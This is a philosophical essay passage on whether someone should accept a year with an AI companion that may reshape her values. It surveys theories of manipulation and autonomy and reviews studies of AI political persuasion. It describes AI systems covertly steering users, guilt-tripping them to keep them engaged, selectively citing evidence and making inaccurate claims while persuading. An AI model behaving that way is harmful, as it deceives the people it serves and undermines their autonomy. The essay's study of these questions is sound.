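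Harman's explanation is that what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves. Once Deborah's child exists, she can reasonably be glad of that child while admitting that it would have been wiser to wait. Before she conceives, she has no such child to love. Harman therefore denies that people should now prefer whatever they will reasonably prefer later, even if they will be in no worse a position to judge then. This is compatible with Schwarz's principle about desires, which covers only changes that come from new evidence. Deborah could have foreseen all the relevant facts, and her preference changes because she becomes attached to her child.

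Kieran Setiya offers an explanation other than love. In a paper summarised on PhilArchive, he argues that people should often affirm an ill-advised decision to have a child because the child's existence matters morally. This helps Maya little unless her companion's existence also matters morally. Harman's account applies to Maya more easily because it also covers changes of character. In one of Harman's examples, someone who likes her tendency to challenge authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She knows the army would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and that she would come to value this. Harman thinks her expected gladness is not a reason to enlist, although it may look like one.

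Being very glad afterwards doesn't justify a choice either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just managing, and who knows that a fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. She will be glad whichever way she chooses, but far more intensely glad if she has the child, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does. Harman thinks she still shouldn't have another. This is awkward for Pettigrew's weighted average, in which a strong enough later preference always outweighs the others. He could reply that he counts the mother's later love because it belongs to one of the selves who will live that life, not because it is evidence that she chose well. Even so, he seems committed to saying that having the child would be prudent if she would love it enough.

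### When someone else makes the decision

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) considers people who justify their treatment of someone else by saying "you'll be glad I did it". An old clown from the Fratellini family reportedly told French television viewers that his father had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. The clown was grateful, but few people would conclude that his father had been entitled to do it.

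Howard also discusses John Rawls's case of a psychiatrist who considers giving a patient shock therapy against her will. The treatment would replace one of her philosophical beliefs with another, and she would then approve of both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist can't justify the treatment by saying she'll be glad of it if she'll be glad because he gave it to her. Howard accepts this but points out that all values have causes, including those that parents give their children through piano lessons. The patient's approval would mean more if she could defend her new belief with reasons of her own than if the treatment had simply implanted the approval.

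Howard's remedy is to predict how the person would feel about each option. The clown would probably have been glad to grow up with unbroken legs, and there would have been nothing suspicious about that, whereas his gladness about his broken legs may just be a way of coping with having fewer choices. Maya would probably be glad to have kept her old life if she declined the companion. If she accepts it and loses touch with her friends, her liking for the AI could partly be a way of making the best of what she has left. Howard thinks that when someone would reasonably be glad of either option, her future attitudes can't settle the matter and the decision must rest on other grounds.

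A similar problem arises in public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made nudging popular, proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) gives the easy case of a heart patient who wants to take his medicine, sometimes forgets, and welcomes text reminders from his doctor. A harder case is Mary, who prefers whichever health plan is the default, whether it is cheap and basic or expensive and comprehensive. Sunstein also recalls the end of *1984*, when Winston Smith comes to love Big Brother. He thinks the test still rules out any nudge whose results people dislike, but that choosing between Mary's plans requires some direct judgement about her welfare.

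Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find that the test is also indeterminate for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think considering welfare might settle such cases, although it is doubtful that such different lives can be compared.

Pettigrew describes a case in which the test gives an answer, but apparently the wrong one. A man is firmly against adopting a child, and his government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he gives in. He comes to love the child, and when he later learns what the government did, he is glad of it. Some people would be glad of their choice but resent having been nudged into it, because they want to make their own decisions, even mistaken ones. The test can allow for this if it covers the nudge as well as the choice. But this parent is glad of both, because without the nudge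 he wouldn't have his child.

### Asking before as well as after

An obvious fix is to require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. The test is whether she would approve if she had all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. Nobody has to ask her, so the test wouldn't spoil nudges that work only when people don't notice them. Under this test, the government could no longer justify its campaign by pointing to the parent's later love, and Deborah couldn't appeal to hers.

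Pettigrew argues that the repair fails in the Unhappy Parent case. The parent would approve of the nudge both before and after it, yet Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to nudge him into a life he would value so much less. The repair also lets the present self veto a change, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks later selves have a claim of their own.

Pettigrew keeps both dates but asks whether, at each one, the nudge would lead to the life that the person ranks higher after weighing the values of all her selves. This protects the unhappy parent, but it also permits the government to nudge the happy parent, who would rather not adopt. Pettigrew begins the paper by saying that a nudge like this doesn't seem legitimate, but ends up allowing it if the person's own weights favour it.

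The revised test doesn't clearly rule out the covert campaign either. Suppose the happy parent's present self hates being manipulated into adopting, and therefore gives that life a utility much lower than 8. If his later self still values it at 128 and has a quarter of the weight, the child-free life, at 12, comes out ahead only if his present self values the life with the child below about −27. Strong enough love for the child can therefore outweigh his objection to the manipulation. Pettigrew's objection to governments shaping people's ends might rule out the campaign, but he raises that objection about people who haven't yet decided how to weigh their selves.

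Whoever applies any of these tests must also decide which habits of thought are irrational. A company might call Maya's preference for her old evenings status quo bias and ask what she would want without it. Pettigrew thinks the test should nearly always use the person's own idea of rationality. That would stop the company from dismissing her preference this way, unless a year with its adviser had also changed her idea of rationality.

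### What later approval can still show

Later approval is still worth something as evidence, and some kinds are worth much more than others. Suppose Maya thinks it equally likely that the year would change her for the better or for the worse. Suppose also that 95% of the people a companion changes for the better are glad afterwards, and so are 90% of those it changes for the worse. Learning that she will be glad should then raise her confidence that the change is a good one from 50% to only

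0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

Now suppose she learns that she would still be glad after finding out exactly how the company had designed the companion to influence her, spending a month without it, and having several long conversations with people who think she made a mistake. If 80% of the people it changed for the better would still be glad, but only 30% of the others, her confidence should rise to

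0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30) ≈ 73%.

These numbers are invented for illustration. The second kind of approval is better evidence because someone the companion has changed for the worse is much less likely to give it.

Each of the three conditions addresses a different cause of misplaced approval. Maya might approve because she believes the companion always gave her its most honest advice. Learning that the company had rewarded it for keeping her online could change her mind. A month away would help show whether her approval depends on daily contact, as the social media user's wish for thirty minutes depends on being logged on. Critics could raise objections the companion never mentioned, or remind her what her evenings with friends were like. She should choose these critics before the year begins, because by the end she may prefer people who agree with her.

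Maya should also distinguish approving of the result from approving of how it came about. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child might be glad of the money and still think the bet was wrong. Maya might be glad that she cares more about strangers but think the company had no right to make her care more. And if she had tried to cancel in March and the company had carried on, her approval at the end of the year would not excuse the company. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, is sceptical that a person's later consent can keep her earlier consent valid after she has tried to revoke it.

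Even approval that passes all these checks may not show that the change was right. The parent the government manipulated already knows how it was done, and he would probably love his child just as much after spending a month away from officials and arguing at length with their critics. Deborah would also pass. The checks are good at detecting approval that depends on deception, continued exposure or hearing only one side, but they can't detect approval that comes from a lasting attachment which would have formed whether or not the decision was a good one.

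Regret is open to the same doubt. If Maya's friends were hurt when she came back to them, she might regret the year because they disapproved of it, even if it had done her good. The woman in Schwarz's lottery example was right to buy a ticket, although she was certain to wish later that she hadn't. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses someone who tries to cross an unsafe bridge and condemns the people who interfere, but his condemnation doesn't make their interference wrong.

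A seemingly safer rule combines the two, allowing you to do something only if you would be glad you did it and would regret not doing it. This gives no support to Deborah, who would be glad either way. Howard accepts a version of this rule. Harman is less sure, because if love can make it reasonable to be glad of the worse outcome, perhaps an aversion can make it reasonable to regret the better one. Harman leaves open whether such aversions exist. If a former user tells Maya he regrets his year with a companion, she can ask him much the same questions she would ask a contented one, including whether he still regretted it after some time away from the people who had told him he should.

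## What separates a reasoned change from manipulation

Being glad of a change or regretting it can't settle whether it was right, so Maya has to look at how the change would come about. In a reasoned change, a person's preferences shift because she responds to evidence, argument or experience that bears on what is worth wanting. Manipulation changes them in some other way. Nearly everyone agrees about the extreme cases, but philosophers disagree about what that other way is. A year of friendly conversation would probably involve both reasoned change and manipulation.

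### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Suppose the companion's maker wants Maya to give up her Thursday dinners with friends because she is offline during them. It could exaggerate how dull the dinners are, make her feel guilty for leaving, or have the companion nag her. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

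The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes a viewer want a drink without deliberating. (Noggle thinks the powers of such methods are almost certainly wildly exaggerated.) The idea fits guilt trips badly, because someone who feels guilty about leaving does think about whether to leave. We could broaden it to cover any non-rational influence, but then it would include dressing up for an interview and showing smokers graphic pictures of what smoking does, which don't seem manipulative. If appeals to emotion can be rational, as seems right, we still need a way to tell the fair ones from the unfair ones, which was the original problem.

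Massimo Renzo suggests that a manipulator uses a person's reason against her rather than bypassing it. The manipulator deliberately interferes with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. This covers guilt trips, and would also cover a companion that got Maya to help strangers by playing on her vanity, even if she ought to help them. Noggle worries that "reasons" could mean several things, such as what is good for her, what she believes is good for her, or what morality requires.

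The trickery account works best for cases like Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and jealousy. In his early version of the account, Noggle proposed that mental states have ideals: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of these ideals. The account fits less well when a parent gives in to a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager may hide nothing and cause no false beliefs.

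Defenders of this account also disagree about whose standards determine whether a belief or emotion is faulty. If the manipulator himself must regard it as faulty, a sincere cult leader may not be manipulating anyone. But if it only has to be faulty in fact, an honest friend who makes a bad argument might count as a manipulator.

Nagging clearly counts as manipulation if manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Iago, however, manipulates Othello with hardly any pressure. Most writers on pressure therefore say only that it is one way to manipulate.

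Joining the accounts with an "or" covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle's recent answer is that both tricks and pressure work by inducing a mistake. A trick gives someone a faulty mental state, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement, like the parent who buys the phone while thinking he shouldn't. But the patient who takes the drug to please his doctor may not have made a mistake, because doing so could be sensible if he will need that doctor for years. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work, and thinks cases are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble operating a person like a machine.

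### Influence that hides

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist's advertisements appear only to people suspected of having depression, and only at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. Someone who clicks would not know why she saw the advertisement at that moment.

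This account clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both usually open, and explains what is wrong with manipulating people for their own good. If a bad habit you had fought all your life suddenly disappeared, you would be happy, but you might also be confused and suspicious about why. Susser and colleagues think that even a well-meaning manipulator harms people by making it harder for them to understand themselves, although a large enough benefit can justify the harm.

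Some manipulation is done openly. Klenk (2021) collects several cases in *(Online) manipulation*. Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York, so he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She cancels. In a case from Moti Gorin, Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, making no secret of why. She relapses and he gets the job. Zaire, who works in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

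Susser and colleagues suspect that in most open cases the manipulator tried to hide what he was doing and failed. They argue that once a person knows about an influence, she can take it into account like any other. That may be true of many guilt trips, but Adams never tried to hide anything, and knowing how the advertisements worked didn't protect Zaire. Klenk adds that whether a salesman's trick is manipulation shouldn't depend on whether the buyer happens to notice it. If it did, teaching the public to be more alert could eliminate manipulation without any change in what salesmen do.

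Maya already knows that the company earns money when she stays subscribed, so hidden influence can't be all she has to worry about. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the system conceals from her. On that definition, Maya would need to recognise flattery and also know what it is for.

### Not caring whether the reasons get through

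Klenk's own account concerns the manipulator's attitude: someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method will reveal to her any reasons she has to do so. Zaire's advertisers fit this account well. They want her to buy baby products and use whatever sells them, whether or not it helps her see any reason to have a child.

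A company that selects its companion's messages purely by whether they keep people subscribed would also fit Klenk's definition. But some of those messages might be good arguments. Suppose the companion gives Maya a sound argument about housing only because sound arguments tend to keep users like her talking. The company has still acted manipulatively under the definition, since it would have used flattery if flattery had worked better. But Maya may have understood the argument and changed her mind for a good reason. Klenk points out that his definition covers manipulative action and not what it is to be manipulated. That leaves a large gap for Maya, who wants to know whether to trust the preference she ends up with.

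A harder case is the parent who gets a two-year-old into the bath by pretending it is a pirate ship, without trying to reveal the reasons for washing. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children and suspects that this is often permissible, because he doesn't use "manipulation" as a criticism. His view is consistent, but it means that calling an influence manipulative doesn't settle whether anyone should object to it.

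### An AI without intentions

Many accounts of manipulation require intent, and it is unclear whether an AI has any. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe AI manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems with each.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system gets in training. Suppose a recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos a user sees, gets a reward for keeping the user engaged over many sessions. It can get more reward by changing the user into someone who is easier to keep engaged. But a system may never learn to act on such an incentive, and a system with random settings could, with extremely bad luck, manipulate people without having an incentive to do so.

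Requiring intent narrows what counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. One possible sign of intent is that the system adapts to keep its influence. If Maya stopped responding to compliments and the companion switched to making her feel guilty, its behaviour would look planned. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but leaving it out would treat a harmful accident during the system's trial and error the same as a reliable strategy.

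Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't agree. Janice's case is a problem for this view, since she knew what her father was doing and could still have gone to New York. It is also hard to say what must be hidden. Maya might know that she is talking to an AI without knowing how the company trained it.

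One way to measure harm is to compare how a person changed with how she would have changed without the system. This requires deciding which differences are bad and what "without the system" means, for example having no companion or using a rival one. If Maya would have drifted towards favouring new building anyway, that doesn't show the drift was good. Counting every intentional influence as manipulation would avoid these judgements, but then an AI maths tutor would count as manipulative for changing what its pupils believe.

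Noggle discusses a simpler system, which tries different notifications and keeps those that hold people's attention. It might settle on messages that make users feel guilty, and most people would call a human who chose those messages manipulative. One could say that manipulation doesn't require an intention, or that it does and the program therefore can't manipulate. A compromise is that the program manipulates in a looser sense. One could also blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent this.

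People, too, can manipulate others without consciously intending to. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, which seems manipulative even though Joan doesn't consciously mean to do it. Careless designers seem the best answer to the question of whom to blame, but that doesn't answer Maya's question. A message that works by making her feel guilty for having dinner with friends gives her no better reason to stay at home if a program found it by trial and error than if a person had written it deliberately.

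### Where a preference came from

The accounts so far mostly describe what the influencer does, whereas theories of autonomy start from the person influenced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into competence, such as being able to reason and control oneself, and authenticity, which means that the desires a person acts on are in some sense her own. Frankfurt holds that a desire is her own if she identifies with it now. The well-known objection is that a manipulator may have shaped her reflective judgements as well as her desires, so some philosophers look at her history.

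Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes John Christman's account of when a person is autonomous with respect to a desire. It requires that she didn't resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

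Maya can apply this to her expected liking for the AI's company. Suppose she could watch the liking grow, conversation by conversation. She might not mind if it grew because the companion was funny and remembered what she said, but she probably would if it grew because the companion sulked whenever she mentioned Thursday. Her answer may change over time, though. By June she may be fond enough of the companion to find the sulking sweet, even though she is still able to reflect. Some people would also resist good changes. A man whose parents taught him to despise his neighbours might well resist if he noticed himself starting to like them.

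*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert, 2009) recounts a later case of Mele's, in which someone uses covert manipulation to turn a woman named Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. She now has his values and acts on them as willingly as he does. Many people think that Manson is responsible for what he does but that Beth isn't, or isn't fully. If so, something about their pasts must make the difference.

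Talbert disagrees. He thinks that if Beth now maliciously injures someone, blame is appropriate because she shows real ill will towards her victim, wherever that ill will came from. Frankfurt also holds that an agent whose psychology somebody has thoroughly manipulated is responsible if she has the right higher-order attitudes to her desires. Both may be right about blame. If the later Maya is cruel to her friends, her friends can resent it whatever the companion did to her. But the fact that Beth would be blameworthy for acting on Manson's values gave the original Beth no reason to welcome them.

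A more general objection is that nobody chooses the causes of their values. Maya got her love of solitude from her genes, her parents and perhaps growing up on a quiet street. If causes she didn't choose make a value inauthentic, her present values are no more authentic than the ones the AI would give her. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* replies that autonomy doesn't require a person to be the ultimate source of her values, only to be able to assess them critically.

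Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* gives two explanations of why victims of brainwashing seem unfree. It may be because they lack ultimate control over what they do, or because the manipulation damaged their psychological capacities. On the first explanation, an ordinary upbringing looks suspect too, since it doesn't give anyone ultimate control either. On the second, parents who leave a child able to question what they taught her differ from a cult that doesn't. The second explanation seems more useful to Maya. Any values she has will have causes, but she can ask whether she would still be able to criticise her values after the year.

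*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical research can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Maya might therefore finish the year with her critical abilities intact and still have some preferences she got through manipulation.

### Three people who come to love jazz

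Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people's values could have developed differently. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. Which view she adopts has to depend on her later experiences, because her early feelings don't settle it. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz in different ways.

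Daniel is bored at a jazz concert but suspects that his friend hears something he doesn't. He listens carefully for several weeks, goes to more concerts and slowly comes to love the music, like the student in the music appreciation class. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing Finley videos about it. Within weeks, Finley is obsessed and going to concerts.

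Loving jazz is harmless, so anything wrong with Elsa's change must lie in how it happened. For Ammann, a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any point. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods then undermined her control. Finley's case is mixed. Finley could have closed the app, but never set out to learn about jazz. The company also selected videos partly for profit, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing.

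Maya would begin more deliberately than Finley, because she has thought about the year in advance. Her politics might change as Daniel's did, if she went looking for the best arguments. But she would probably come to like the companion's company as Finley did, because it was there on hundreds of evenings.

Children are a hard case for the criterion. A six-year-old doesn't choose her school, can't leave it and isn't yet able to judge much of what it teaches. By Ammann's standard she looks more like Elsa than Daniel. Yet it seems fine to teach her to share and tell the truth, and if adults didn't shape her values, her classmates would. One repair is to ask whether her upbringing gives her the power to revise those values later. Two schools might both teach that stealing is wrong, but one explains why and lets pupils argue, while the other punishes them for asking. Only the first prepares them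 to correct what it taught them. A company that reshapes an adult can't use this excuse, because she already has the power to direct herself.

The criterion also has trouble with changes that nobody can safely interrupt. Suppose that quitting a ten-week treatment for a fear of crowds halfway through would leave patients worse off than before. A patient who understood this and chose to begin would have directed the change even though she couldn't safely stop it. Being able to stop and making an informed choice at the start therefore both seem to be forms of control. But Maya knows less about her year than the patient knows about the treatment, so her choice at the start is less informed.

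Ammann accepts that the criterion would forbid some good changes. It would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. That seems reasonable for a rule about technologies that reach millions of people, since it also rules out much worse buttons. But accepting the rule doesn't imply that every change a person can't stop is manipulation.

### When being convinced is evidence

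If a change involves a claim that could be true or false, Maya can also ask how much she learns from the fact that someone convinced her of it. Suppose she starts out 50% confident of some claim about housing. An honest teacher would convince her with a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the teacher convinces her, her confidence should be

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

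Now suppose a very skilful persuader would convince her with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. These are the same figures as for her gladness about the year, so if he convinces her, her confidence should again rise only to about 51%.

The table also shows what she should think if she isn't convinced, and it adds the case of a reserved teacher who seldom convinces anyone. All the numbers are illustrative.

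| Who is arguing | Chance of convincing her if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Her confidence if convinced | Her confidence if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest teacher | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |
| Reserved teacher | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% | 46% |
| Skilful persuader | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |

How strong the evidence is when someone convinces her depends on how much more often they succeed with true claims than with false ones. Both teachers succeed four times as often with true claims, so being convinced by either is equally good evidence. The persuader convinces her more often than either teacher does, but she learns almost nothing when he succeeds and more when he fails.

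After talking to the persuader, Maya may well feel 95% confident rather than 51%. Briggs would then have her subtract 0.95 − 0.51 = 0.44, but she would find that hard to do once the claim simply seemed true.

These calculations use only the fact that someone convinced her. If she can check the argument herself, she has more information, and a valid proof is just as good when it comes from a liar. But few arguments about housing are like proofs, because most depend on evidence that somebody has selected.

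Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about recent crashes. The crashes happened, but you come away with a false idea of the danger. The companion could do the same with research. Suppose there are twenty equally good studies of whether building lowers rents. If building does lower rents, twelve will be favourable, and if it doesn't, eight will. Maya starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it does, and the companion shows her five favourable studies, all real and accurately described.

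If it had picked the five at random, they would be strong evidence. Of the possible sets of five studies, 792 are entirely favourable if building lowers rents, and only 56 are if it doesn't. Her confidence should rise to

792 / (792 + 56) ≈ 93%.

But if the companion looked for five favourable studies, it could have found them whether or not building lowers rents, so her confidence should stay at 50%. She has read the same five studies in both cases, so to know what they show, she needs to know how the companion chose them or, better, how all twenty came out.

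### Three tests for Maya's year

Maya could ask whether the process would have worked as well for the opposite conclusion. The chatbot that made the same people stricter or more lenient in their moral judgements, depending on which way it pushed, does badly on this test. Maya can't easily run the test on herself, because once the companion has persuaded her of one side, she no longer hears the case for the other with the same views she started with. Researchers can run it by randomly assigning people to an AI that argues for or against a conclusion.

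This test is less useful for tastes. Daniel's method might have taught him to love opera just as well, but that isn't an objection to the method, because loving opera doesn't contradict loving jazz. The test also misses manipulation that promotes true beliefs. If the company allowed guilt trips only in support of true claims, the companion would convince people of true things far more often than false ones, as a good teacher does. Maya would have good evidence for what she came to believe, but the company would still have manipulated her into believing it.

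She could also ask whether she would still accept the influence if she knew all about it. Susser and colleagues argue that telling someone she is a target isn't enough, because she also needs to know who is influencing her, what strategies they are using and why. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests a version of this disclosure by measuring whether users' beliefs shift less when an interface reveals a chatbot's manipulative tactics.

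An influence can still work on someone who has been told about it but doesn't accept it. The advertisements still worked on Zaire, and Adams's drinking still worked on Wilson, but neither woman had accepted what was happening to her. Even sincere acceptance can mislead if the process has already changed what a person is willing to accept, as happened to the parent whose government manipulated him into adopting. Maya would do better to decide whether she accepts the companion's influence before the year begins, with a description of its methods in front of her.

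Finally, she could ask whether she could have stopped the change. Elsa probably couldn't have. But this test also counts against the six-year-old's schooling and the treatment for fear of crowds, which both seem acceptable, and it may allow many changes that aren't. Maya can cancel at any renewal, but that protects her only if she would still notice a good reason to cancel and act on it. Some influence is also over before anyone thinks of stopping it. A nervous traveller at the departure gate is free to walk away from someone who mentions three recent plane crashes, but the remark takes only about ten seconds.

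## How far AI changes what people believe and want

Maya's forecast is based on a handful of people who spent a year with an AI companion. Researchers have measured AI's influence on many thousands more, mostly by asking for their political opinions before and after a conversation. The effects are large just after someone has discussed an issue with an AI, but much smaller months later or when the AI only mentions the issue in passing.

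### One conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The more than 91,000 persuasive conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they moved opinion by 9.4 points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it wrote.

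Newer models are more persuasive than professionals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved people by about 14 points on British policy questions. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the questions, had been paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Among people who started out opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

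AI can also persuade people to give away small amounts of money. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence, even though the canvassers came from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity.

### What does the persuading

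AI seems to persuade people largely by giving them a great deal of information. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions. Models that simply had to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models that had to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Reframing the issue in moral terms did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model personal details, such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for her opinion, added less than one point. (A companion would know far more than that about Maya by the end of a year, so this result may not carry over to her.)

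The 2026 experiments support the same explanation. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims, and debaters who had trained against the AI were just as persuasive as it was.

This is partly reassuring, because changing your mind after hearing relevant facts is closer to reasoned change than giving in to flattery. But about a fifth of the claims in the 2025 experiments were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, and whatever made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate too. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when it was instructed to provide information, and 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

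The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the partner had made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. If Maya felt well informed about rents after an evening with the companion, that feeling would be poor evidence that she was.

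Studies have found that AI can talk people both out of conspiracy theories and into them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to an AI durably reduced people's belief in such theories. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) But Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work by Costello and others in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. An AI that could only argue people out of false beliefs would resemble the honest teacher, who succeeds much more often with true claims. Since AI can do both, its success in convincing someone may be better evidence of what it was instructed to argue than of whether the theory is true.

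### Eight weeks of quiet argument

People don't usually open a chatbot to have it change their politics, so Velez and colleagues tested persuasion in something closer to ordinary use. They built their own assistant, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the researchers randomly divided them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of those groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

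Eight weeks of quiet argument moved support for a universal $1,500 monthly government payment by 1 percentage point, and the uncertainty range included zero. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a fuller three-question scale, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the quiet argument, at 0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034.

The quiet version had few chances to change users' views. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to influence never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject came up, the assistant typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity probably isn't the whole explanation, because users whose habits gave the assistant the most openings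 had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, yet their views changed no more. The researchers suggest that a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the persuasive power AI has shown in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. That offers some reassurance about elections, since most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. It is less reassuring for Maya, who expects to spend many hours discussing housing and morality with an adviser she has chosen. Her year would be more like a series of open conversations than eight weeks of passing remarks. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or add to them, and Maya's political forecast depends heavily on the answer.

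The open conversation also moved supporters of basic income away from it by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22. These shifts may all have been reasonable, because a person who has heard only one side should usually move a little when she hears a good case for the other.

### How long it lasts

The 21 points come from asking people straight after the conversation. Several of the researchers went back to their participants later.

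| Experiment | What the AI influenced | Time until the later survey | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Views of social media | 3 weeks | About 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Charitable giving | About 4.5 months | None detectable |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

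(The first row comes from a separate test, in which users had to discuss social media with an assistant that either praised it or gave a balanced view.)

In the last row, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. If the 21 points on basic income shrank by the same proportion, about 3 would be left. This is only a rough guide because the countries and issues differ, but it suggests that the gap between one open conversation and eight weeks of quiet argument would be much smaller a year later.

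An argument Maya had with the companion in January would therefore probably have little effect on her opinion by December, unless the companion kept returning to it. Even then, her new opinion might fade after she cancelled. A month away would probably be too short to tell whether it would fade, since more than a third of the effect of a single conversation can last that long. Six months would be a better test, although she would be much less likely to complete it.

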